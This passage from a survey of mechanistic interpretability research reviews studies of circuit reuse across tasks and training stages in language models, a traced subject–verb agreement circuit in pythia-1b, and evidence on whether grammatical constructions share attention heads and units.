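Cross-task faithfulness can also mislead when two tasks have mostly the same answers. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) compares circuits for simple edits to a sequence, such as copying it or swapping items in it. The copying circuit scores 0.64 on swapping when every output token counts, but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two tasks need different answers. The circuit was only copying, which gives the right output for much of a swapped sequence.

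### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether a circuit describes only one model at one moment of its training. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They found circuits for IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and gendered pronouns in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training.

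Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which helps with the greater-than task by promoting the next item in a series, lost this function late in training as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance stayed stable, so other heads must have compensated.

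To find out whether the algorithm changed as well, the researchers measured how much of the IOI behaviour depends on each of its main steps:

importance of a step = effect of ablating that step's heads / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that point

For example, they compared the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name-movers with the combined effect of all earlier heads on them. These scores stayed fairly steady once the circuit formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, in which name-movers promote the right name and negative heads suppress the wrong one.

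The scores were also high in the larger Pythia models, with some variation. For instance, the larger models' circuits include duplicate-token heads, but the circuit in Pythia-160m does not. Tigges and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn about larger models and other stages of training from circuits in small, fully trained models. But their evidence for a stable algorithm comes only from IOI and from one family of models trained on the same data. They expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

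Merullo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI are also in the top ten for Colored Objects, compared with none in GPT-2 XL. But four of XL's top ten IOI heads also act as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both tasks. The larger model seems to have more heads that can perform each role, so the overlap between the top ten heads understates how much the tasks have in common.

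The results for Pythia are hard to reconcile with those of Xu, who found that ablating five name-mover candidates in Pythia 1B raised IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and changed the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average. These heads do matter, but other heads can compensate for some of them. Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required an effect on the answer.

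Some evidence suggests that components also correspond across model sizes in a newer family. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) trains a mapping from component scores in a smaller Llama-3 model to scores in a larger one. On subtraction, the circuits the mapping predicts are about as faithful as circuits found directly in the larger model. Because the mapping is trained, this result does not show that matching components work in the same way.

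### Tests in larger models

Later work confirms that tasks share components in models of several billion parameters, but it also makes this sharing look less significant. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included IOI, addition, true-or-false logic and school science questions. If a circuit is specific to its task, ablating it should harm that task more than ablating another task's circuit would. They measured

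specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the other five circuits

With the standard discovery method, a task's own circuit mattered to it only 0.7 percentage points more than the circuit for an unrelated task. A second method gave a gap of 5.4 points. Under the standard method, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

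In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs. These MLPs may do work that any task requires, such as converting tokens into a usable form. Li and Subramani therefore object to inferring a shared algorithm from shared components, and cite the 78 per cent overlap between IOI and Colored Objects as an example.

This criticism is right about raw overlap but applies less well to the rest of Merullo and colleagues' evidence. They counted only attention heads for those two tasks, most of the same heads are missing from the greater-than circuit, and they tested what several of the shared heads do.

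Li and Subramani also looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons. These were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied widely between prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89 per cent for whole components. The amount of reuse therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts compared.

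Cross-task tests in larger models show more separation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) studied five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for "two times one plus three", but spelling out the same expression without calculating it gave a different circuit. Arithmetic circuits did not work on linguistic tasks, even when both tasks were about which parts of an expression or sentence belong together.

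Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar divide between tasks about the form of language and tasks such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits had higher cross-task faithfulness on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind. Overlap did not show the divide clearly, because even the circuits for different grammatical tasks had little in common.

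These results are compatible with the lack of specificity Li and Subramani report. Kisako and colleagues compared edges and kept one circuit while replacing the rest of the model's activations, whereas Li and Subramani removed whole components. An MLP can be necessary for both addition and grammar even if each task depends on different connections to it. In GPT-2 small, too, unrelated circuits had a node overlap of at least 0.25, but their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

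The evidence on shared function is more mixed. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks often has a different output in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tests this more directly in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts state whether there are links from A to B, B to C and A to C. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A to C through B, and another asks whether there is a direct link from A to C.

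The researchers shifted one head's output slightly and measured how later components responded. In the smallest model, changing only the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on another, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and lowered its influence on a later point in the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346. In two of the larger models, they also added a vector early in the network that made the model answer about a different link from the one in the written instruction. The same later heads then responded to different facts.

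To measure how much the change of role matters, Mohapatra and Bassett predicted one head's response to another from measurements with and without the added vector. Using the measurements from the matching condition instead of the average of both reduced the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen3-14B, so the strength of the change varies between the models.

Whether these heads "do the same thing" depends partly on how specifically their function is described. A head that reads whichever fact the instruction specifies has one function if described generally and several if described in detail. Similarly, the mover heads in GPT-2 medium can be described as copying in both tasks, or as copying names in one and colours in the other. The general description is useful only if it predicts what the head will do in a new task, as it did when Merullo and colleagues redirected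 the S-inhibition heads.

### Reuse and general ability

That prediction is the best argument for studying small tasks. Researchers used an account of how GPT-2 small handles names to work out how to correct a larger model's mistakes about colours, and they correctly predicted which other heads would change. Someone studying Colored Objects in isolation might not have tried those four heads, since they contribute little to the model's normal answers.

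The evidence for reuse between IOI and Colored Objects comes from a single pair of tasks that was not chosen at random. Merullo and colleagues were already studying Colored Objects when they noticed that it seemed to need a strategy like the one in the IOI circuit. They acknowledge not knowing how general the circuit is beyond the tasks they examined. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes from the literature that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. It also notes that its own two tasks both require a yes-or-no answer, so heads that transfer between them might handle the answer rather than the evidence. IOI and Colored Objects have a similar weakness, because both end with copying a word from the prompt and the clearest overlap is in the heads that do the copying.

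A model can also reuse parts from one task in another and still do the second task badly. GPT-2 medium ranks the right name above the wrong one in every IOI prompt that Merullo and colleagues tested. Most of the same heads are available for Colored Objects, but the model gets about half of those prompts wrong. The researchers suspect that information about which object the question mentions arrives too late for the S-inhibition heads to use, because the content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If so, to predict a model's abilities, researchers would need to know whether each reusable part receives the right information early enough, as well as which parts the model has.

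## How one grammatical rule, subject–verb agreement, is traced as a circuit

English speakers say "the key is" but "the keys are". This rule, subject–verb agreement, was a standard test of language models' grammar before anyone looked for circuits in them. Later circuit studies of it show how the methods work on a target that comes from linguistics.

Subject–verb agreement can be studied both as a narrow algorithmic task and as part of broad linguistic competence. The model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with the single token "is", and there is one obvious wrong answer, "are". Changing "key" to "keys" reverses the right answer and leaves the other words alone, as activation patching requires. But the answer also depends on the structure of the sentence. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "cabinets", would choose "are". Linguists call such a noun an attractor.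 Counting which words tend to occur close together is not enough either, because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb.

### Three jobs and two scores

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, argue that even the smallest possible circuit for agreement has to store the subject's number (singular or plural), carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form.

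They looked for such a circuit in pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, and in ten copies of the smaller pythia-410m, each trained from a different random starting point. Their prompts resemble the sentence about the key. One is "The guard near the doctors", where the next word should be "is", "was" or "has". They used 400 pairs of sentences to find components and another 192 to test them. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

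Their basic measure is the agreement gap:

G = average of log (P(verb that fits the original subject) / P(verb that fits the changed subject))

In the fully trained pythia-1b, G is +3.48 on the original sentences, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the changed sentences, where the other verb is right, G is −3.48. Two scores then show how much of this depends on a set of components:

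necessity = (G(original) − G(components averaged)) / G(original)

sufficiency = (G(original) − G(components swapped)) / (G(original) − G(changed))

"Averaged" means ablation with average activations, and "swapped" means patching from the changed sentence. For the final circuit in pythia-1b, averaging reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 2.72 / 3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping only the circuit's activations lowers the gap to −2.29, a change of 5.77. Changing the noun itself lowers it by 6.96, so sufficiency is 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 per cent.

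In a sufficiency test, unlike a faithfulness test, the rest of the model runs normally and can do any processing that singular and plural sentences both require. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because it is hard to define what is outside the circuit when testing a single component. Their scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the faithfulness scores for IOI.

### Finding the heads and neurons

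Pythia-1b has only 128 attention heads, so the researchers could test them all. They intervened on each head at the last word before the verb and calculated its necessity and sufficiency.

The feed-forward layers have more than 130,000 neurons, so the researchers first estimated which ones mattered, using a method called relevance patching:

score of a neuron = average of (its activation × change in G per unit of activation)

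The second factor is a gradient. The method calculates it on a simplified version of the model with the nonlinear steps frozen, because ordinary gradients can be misleading when a network's response is curved. A high score suggests that the neuron pushes the model towards the right verb. Yao and colleagues treated the scores only as hypotheses and intervened on the top-ranked neurons to test them.

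To compare circuits at different stages of training, they counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50 per cent on both scores.

### The circuit changes after the model has learned the rule

At step 512 of training, none of the models could do the task. They preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b got both sentences right in 99.0 per cent of pairs, and the median for the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 94.8 per cent in pythia-1b by the end of training. The remaining errors involved attractors.

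Behaviour was therefore fairly stable from step 2,000 on, but the circuit in pythia-1b was not:

| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Head 15.7 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 per cent | below 3.5 per cent |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 per cent | 21.6 per cent |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 per cent | 41.1 per cent |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 per cent | 54.9 per cent |
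| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 per cent | 67.1 per cent |

Each head's figure is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The set of neurons had done most of its shrinking by step 18,000, and it later grew slightly. The later sets consist mostly of neurons from the earlier, larger ones, and 18 of the 21 neurons at step 18,000 remain in the final set. Many of the neurons that had worked through head 15.7 later worked through head 13.7 instead.

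The smaller models followed a similar course, except for two whose training had sudden setbacks. In those two, the number of neurons jumped back up at the setback, and the new sets shared almost no neurons with the old ones. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six of the ten models. By the end, it was anywhere from layer 16 to layer 23 of 24, although the models differed only in their random starting points.

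This fits what Tigges and colleagues saw in other Pythia circuits, where heads changed function while performance stayed stable. It also means that a list of heads describes one copy of a model at one point in training. The three jobs are more likely to be general. Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuit shrinks and moves, but they suggest that the large early circuit forms from whatever features are useful, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialized one.

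### Eighteen neurons and one head

The researchers built an even smaller circuit by hand for the fully trained pythia-1b. They started with 21 promising neurons and head 13.7, then removed three neurons that made little difference. The remaining 18 neurons and the head have the following roles.

Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond at the subject when it is a plural noun and stay close to zero when it is singular. The researchers checked this with 447 pairs of nouns, such as "key" and "keys", and 144 other words. The neurons respond to singular nouns in much the same way as to verbs and adjectives, so in effect they mark only the plural.

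Head 13.7 carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word before the verb. Its output there is a vector of 256 numbers, but the researchers found that a single direction in that space accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Changing only this direction gives a sufficiency of 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the whole head, while changing the rest of the output has almost no effect.

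Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then adjust the verbs' scores. Three push towards the right form; one, for example, is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have". The other five push against the right form, and ablating all five increases the agreement gap by about 25 per cent. These five resemble the negative name-movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the score of the right name.

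The researchers compared this circuit with its "scope", which is head 13.7 plus all the neurons in the layers and positions they searched. The scope has about 6,000 times as many neurons, but its scores are only 5 points higher, at 83 per cent for necessity and 88 per cent for sufficiency. When they left the circuit alone and replaced activations in the rest of the scope with those from other sentences, the agreement gap hardly changed, even if those sentences had subjects of the opposite number. This is good evidence that they found most of what matters within the scope.

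But the scope leaves out part of the mechanism. It excludes the first feed-forward layer at the subject because ablating that layer damages the model's predictions generally. Yao and colleagues think this layer may be where the model determines a noun's number. It also excludes the neurons at the preposition, although head 13.7 reads number information from there about half as strongly as from the subject. A second head, 15.2, carries a weaker signal.

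The circuit shows how the number of "key" reaches the verb, but not why head 13.7 reads from "key" rather than "cabinets". This is the largest omission, because choosing the right noun is what makes agreement a test of sentence structure. The plural detectors do not explain the choice, since they respond to plural nouns in general and would presumably respond to "cabinets" too.

The 18 neurons may also be only one of several sets that would work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for agreement circuits in five Pythia models, finding some with common words and others with rare words. The circuits had different edges, but the edges specific to one set of words also helped with the others, and a shared core kept nearly all of the accuracy. They concluded that a discovery method may pick one of several interchangeable circuits. Yao and colleagues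 do not claim that their circuit is the smallest or the best.

### The circuit on other sentences

The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "near the doctors". They then tested it on sentences with a relative clause (a clause that describes a noun) and on sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
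|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The guard near the doctors" | 78 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Simple | "The guard" | 67 per cent | 78 per cent |
| WikiText | "The origins of Imagism" | 73 per cent | 82 per cent |

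The circuit works about as well on relative clauses as on the sentences used to find it. It does worst on simple sentences, where the subject is the last word before the verb, so its grammatical number doesn't have to be carried across other words.

Sufficiency also stayed between 81 and 88 per cent when the researchers added adjectives, used new nouns and verbs, or started the sentence with a phrase such as "At the office". That phrase puts another noun before the subject, so the circuit is unlikely to work only for the first noun in a sentence.

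Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", did cause a failure. Sufficiency fell to 42 per cent, although the model itself handled the adverb without difficulty. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the output work only right after a noun phrase. The object relative clauses are consistent with this, because "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb but is still a noun phrase. After an adverb, the model must be relying mostly on components outside the circuit.

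The WikiText result is also narrower than it sounds. It comes from only 80 sentences, which all begin with "The" and the subject. The researchers changed past-tense verbs to the present where necessary and wrote the opposite-number versions by hand. The sentences have far more varied vocabulary than the templates, but much the same structure.

### Earlier work on structures and languages

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) compared agreement across six sentence structures. They gave one neuron at a time the activation it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or vice versa, and measured how the verb probabilities changed.

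Finlayson and colleagues found two patterns in GPT-2. When the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effects of the important neurons grow towards the top of the network. When anything comes between them, even one adverb, the effects peak in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to nearly zero. Transformer-XL, another model that reads from left to right, showed the same split. XLNet, which learns from words in many different orders, had one pattern in all cases. Finlayson and colleagues took the split as a sign of two mechanisms, though where neurons matter is only indirect evidence of what they do.

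They also found that similar structures tended to share more of their important neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlap between structures closely matched the researchers' own estimates of syntactic similarity, but they selected the layer where the match was best.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used four of these structures to test circuits made of features instead of heads or neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. People find such features easier to interpret than neurons. In Pythia-70m, fewer than 100 features and error terms (the parts of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct) accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

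That number isn't directly comparable to the 18 neurons in pythia-1b. Marks and colleagues used a different model and measured faithfulness with everything else ablated, so their neurons had to account for much more of the behavior.

They examined in detail the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Some of its features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a phrase or clause that describes the subject, and help move the number to the end of that phrase or clause. The circuit overlapped considerably with the one for prepositional phrases, and less with those for the two structures in which the verb directly follows its subject. However, they kept the circuit small enough to label by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21, so the description covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

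All three studies found that models handle prepositional phrases and relative clauses alike, but handle agreement between neighbouring words at least partly differently. Because the studies used different models and methods, their shared finding is more convincing than a result from any one of them alone.

Agreement circuits can also share parts across languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. They also found one head that carries the subject's number in a single direction. (This head is also numbered 13.7, but head numbers do not correspond between models.) A neuron in the same layer reads this signal, and favours plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Adding the direction from English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones changed the model's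 choice from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The top non-verb predictions mostly stayed the same. The researchers found similar heads in two other Gemma models. However, in Gemma 2 2B, the one of these two for which they report this test in most detail, only the plural predictions flipped completely.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They measured how much each head mattered in each language. In these measurements, languages whose verbs change with the subject resembled one another more than they resembled languages whose verbs do not. English was closer to the first group in the third person singular, the only place where most English verbs change. This suggests that models reuse the same heads for the same grammatical task. But the prompts had the form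 "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", with the pronoun right before the verb, so they test verb endings more than the ability to find a subject in a sentence.

### Broad or narrow

This result is arguably broad because the circuit follows a rule of grammar across many of the sentences the rule applies to. Yao and colleagues found the circuit using one template, and it still worked with relative clauses, new words and text that people had written for other purposes. The IOI circuits, by contrast, often failed to transfer between variants, though the tests were different. The Spanish result is even harder to explain as an accident of wording. A linguist would also expect these cases to follow the same rule, so the tests check a prediction about which sentences the model should treat alike.

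One reason to call it narrow is that Yao and colleagues tested only sentences in which the verb belongs to the main clause. They did not test "The friend that the lawyers like", where the verb has to agree with the second noun, and this is one of the structures for which the earlier studies found a different pattern. The 18-neuron circuit also comes from one copy of one model, in English, and finding it took a good deal of manual work. The researchers list the single language and the single rule as limitations. Agreement is also one of the easier parts of grammar for language models, so success here may say little about the harder parts. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal studies have largely left unexplored how far different constructions share attention heads.

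The evidence supports a fairly broad claim about how pythia-1b carries a subject's number to a later verb, but not yet the stronger claim that the circuit explains the model's command of agreement. The circuit does not account for how the model identifies the subject. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to trace what directs the head to "key" instead of "cabinets" and show that the same mechanism finds the right noun when the subject is inside a relative clause.

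## Do different grammatical constructions share machinery?

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b covers one rule of English. If a model also has general grammatical knowledge, some of its parts should matter for many rules, and researchers should be able to find those parts and change what they do. Four groups have published searches for such parts since 2025. They examined different parts of the model, from single numbers in its vectors to whole attention heads, and their results seem to conflict.

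### Units that respond to errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covered the most grammar, using all 67 BLiMP sets. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their "units" are the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. GPT2-XL, for example, has 48 layers with 1,600 numbers each, or 76,800 units.

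They borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions for recognizing faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. For each BLiMP set, they ran a model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and recorded every unit's activation at the last token. They then tested how reliably the absolute value of the activation differed between the two kinds of sentence, and kept the 1 per cent of units with the strongest difference (768 in GPT2-XL).

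The selections were stable. When the researchers split a BLiMP set in half and selected units from each half separately, the two selections shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1 per cent, about what two random selections would share.

They next compared the units for different phenomena. BLiMP's designers had grouped the 67 sets into 12 categories on theoretical grounds, and sets in the same category did share more units on average. But three categories, all of them kinds of agreement, accounted for most of this difference:

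| Kind of agreement | Example | Average overlap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "these books" | 68.9 per cent |
| Subject and verb | "the keys are" | 40.3 per cent |
| Anaphor (a word like "herself") and the noun it refers to | "the girl saw herself" | 23.1 per cent |

Different kinds of agreement also shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with one another, but 6 to 8 per cent with everything else. The sets on quantifiers shared almost no units with one another, and neither did the sets on irregular verb forms, although the units for each set were stable. No unit in any model was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 sets. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1 per cent for 52 of them.

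In Gemma, agreement categories again tended to stand out in Russian and Chinese. Agreement units overlapped by 10 per cent between Russian and English but only 2 per cent between Chinese and English. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models and that the models have no generic units for syntax. Their own check on word meaning weakens the first conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule of syntax. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. The researchers point out that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but it is only slightly lower, and it is well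 above the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

Ignoring the sign can also exclude informative units. A unit with an activation of +2 after every grammatical sentence and −2 after every ungrammatical one would separate them perfectly, but this method would not select it because the two activations have the same size.

### Ablating the units

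To test whether the units matter, the researchers selected them using half of a BLiMP set, set their activations to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when random units were zeroed. The drop was 20.9 points for Gemma, 12.7 for Mistral, and between 3.9 and 5.5 for four other models. For DeepSeek it was 0.8 points, less than the average drop from zeroing random units.

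The contrast with random units shrinks under other settings:

| What the researchers ablated | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent of units, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1 per cent, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5 per cent, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1 per cent, set to an average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

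The test in the last row used a single average for all units in all layers, whereas the IOI study used a separate average for each component. In five of the seven models, the single average was so close to zero that the test nearly repeated the one in the second row. The extra damage from random units therefore probably came from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

In their 2025 study of formal and functional tasks, Hanna and colleagues criticize an earlier paper that used the same method to look for a "language network" in models. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Comparing activation sizes tends to select these outliers, and setting them to zero damages a model regardless of their function. The random labels in the unit study are a good answer to the criticism about selection, because outliers should have appeared in both halves regardless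 of the labels. They don't address the criticism about damage, since an outlier can respond to errors and also damage the model when removed.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka class the unit study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues as probing and object that it does not verify the units' effect on behaviour. This is wrong about the study as a whole, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated each phenomenon's units and tested the model on that phenomenon. But the objection is fair to the claim about sharing, because they did not ablate the units that two kinds of agreement share and check whether both got worse. They call their own analyses primarily correlational and say that the shared units need more causal tests.

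### One direction for seven constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied a single family of constructions. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him". Each of their seven constructions offers a contrast of this kind:

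| Construction | With a filler, and next word | Without a filler, and next word | Count in 16,622 web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | "I know who the man liked", "." | "I know that the man liked", "him" | 308, with the row below |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | "I wonder who the man liked", "." | "I wonder if the man liked", "him" | |
| Main question | "Who did the man like", "?" | "Did the man like", "him" | 82 |
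| Relative clause | "The boy who the man liked", "was" | "The boy and the man liked", "him" | 504 |
| Cleft | "It was the boy that the man liked", "." | "It was clear that the man liked", "the boy" | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | "Who the man liked", "was" | "That the man liked", "it" | 6 |
| Topicalization | "Actually, the boy the man liked", "." | "Actually, the man liked", "the boy" | 6 |

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a relative of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a whole vector, while their version of DAS replaces only its value along one direction:

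new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the model's vector at some position in the sentence without a filler, s is its vector at the same position in the sentence with one, and a is a vector of length 1. If b's component along a is 0.2 and s's is 3, the researchers add 2.8 times a to b, which changes only that component. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a until the model, with this change to b, predicts the next word that suits the sentence with the filler. In effect, they try to insert the information that there is a filler into a sentence that has none.

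The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Suppose "him" was 20 times as probable as a full stop before the change, and the full stop was 5 times as probable as "him" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 100, so the score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

To test for shared structure, Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction on all but one of the constructions and tested it on the one left out. They also tested it on two controls. One was subject–verb agreement, and the other used sentences in which the next word depends on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or not ("ran"), so the candidate next words are familiar but there is no filler. In single-clause sentences, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the left-out constructions than on either control at every position they tested. The main results come from a 1.4-billion-parameter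 Pythia model, and two larger Pythia models gave similar results.

The constructions therefore share something, but it is not quite the abstract dependency of linguistic theory. At the verb, the score averaged about 9.1, and it was about 4.3 higher when the training and test fillers were both people or both things than when they differed. Linguists do not usually think that "who" and "what" call for different structures. Whether the training set included the tested construction made no significant difference at the verb, though it did at earlier positions.

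Sharing was also uneven. Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on one construction at a time and measured how well it worked on each of the others. Directions trained on common constructions tended to work on other constructions, and directions trained elsewhere tended to work on rare ones. The researchers suggest that a model sees too few pseudo-clefts to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it relies on the one for common constructions that resemble them. But directions trained on relative clauses, the most common construction, worked poorly on others, and directions trained on other constructions had little effect on topicalization, one of the two rarest. The researchers explain both exceptions by how little these constructions resemble the rest. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and with so few constructions, almost any trend will have exceptions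 that can be explained.

The effect also weakened across clauses. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" is the object of the second verb, "liked". A direction trained on sentences with one clause worked up to "nurse", had much less effect at "said", and recovered gradually towards "liked". The early success is weak evidence that the direction transfers, because a model that processes text from left to right has no information yet about the second clause. Since a filler can be any number of clauses away from its gap, the weakening seriously limits the claim that the model has one general mechanism.

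In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used the same method to compare main questions with topicalization in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model was trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. Their results suggest that a shared mechanism can develop from this much text, but that it varies with the particular words and constructions and develops only after far more input than children need.

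### The same three heads

Kumon and Yanaka had two objections to the work on directions. Different heads could handle two constructions and still leave similar vectors in the residual stream. Also, because DAS learns its direction from examples, it can learn something specific to those examples.

They therefore used ordinary activation patching, which involves no training, on individual attention heads and MLPs. They kept the seven constructions but drew the sentences from a vocabulary of 4,275 words, with several possible fillers and next words. Their main model was Pythia 1B, in which Yao and colleagues traced agreement.

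The pattern was much the same for all seven constructions. MLPs process the filler in the early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers, mainly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, then carry information about it to the verb, and later MLPs turn that information into a prediction. Sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", which also require the model to use an earlier word, produced a different pattern. The same three heads also stood out in 20 embedded questions from real web text. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models showed shared heads too, though not in the same layers.

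This largely answers the first objection. At least in Pythia 1B, similar vectors come from the same heads rather than from different heads with similar outputs.

The researchers then ran both methods on a second test set with entirely different vocabulary and new sentence templates. Patching gave about the same scores as before, but DAS did not generalize. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS found weaker effects than patching when applied to attention outputs, especially in the early and middle layers, so anyone relying on DAS would have placed more of the mechanism in later layers. The two methods agreed better when the researchers applied DAS to single heads.

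DAS failed when Kumon and Yanaka changed both the vocabulary and the templates, though their test does not show which change caused the failure. This casts doubt on the numbers in the earlier study, whose test sentences came from the same templates as its training sentences. It casts less doubt on the conclusion, because a direction that fit only peculiarities of its training sentences should not have worked on a construction absent from them. However, the templates resemble one another, and nearly all of them end in words like "the man liked".

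A construction's frequency affected how quickly the shared mechanism developed for it. At step 4,000 of training, the patching scores for embedded questions had nearly reached their final level. The scores for pseudo-clefts, which are about 50 times rarer in the web sample above, were still below their final level at step 10,000. By the end of training, the model used the same heads for both constructions. These results don't rely on DAS, and they support the idea that the model develops a mechanism for common constructions and later uses it for rare ones.

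### Turning the heads up

If the three heads process filler-gap dependencies in general, strengthening them should improve the model's performance on sentences not used to find them. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. They used only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens, because length affects a sentence's probability.

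With one exception, accuracy on the filler-gap sets rose with the factor or stayed level where it was already near its maximum. The heads had come from sentences in which the gap was the object of the verb, but the gains extended to sets where the gap was the subject or the object of a preposition, and to sets with a long distance between filler and gap. This is somewhat reassuring after the weak transfer across clauses.

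Accuracy also rose noticeably on several other phenomena, including binding, quantifiers, negative polarity items and "islands" (phrases that a filler cannot come from). Subject–verb agreement improved only in sets where another noun stands between the subject and the verb. The researchers suggest that the heads may track hierarchical sentence structure in general, not just fillers.

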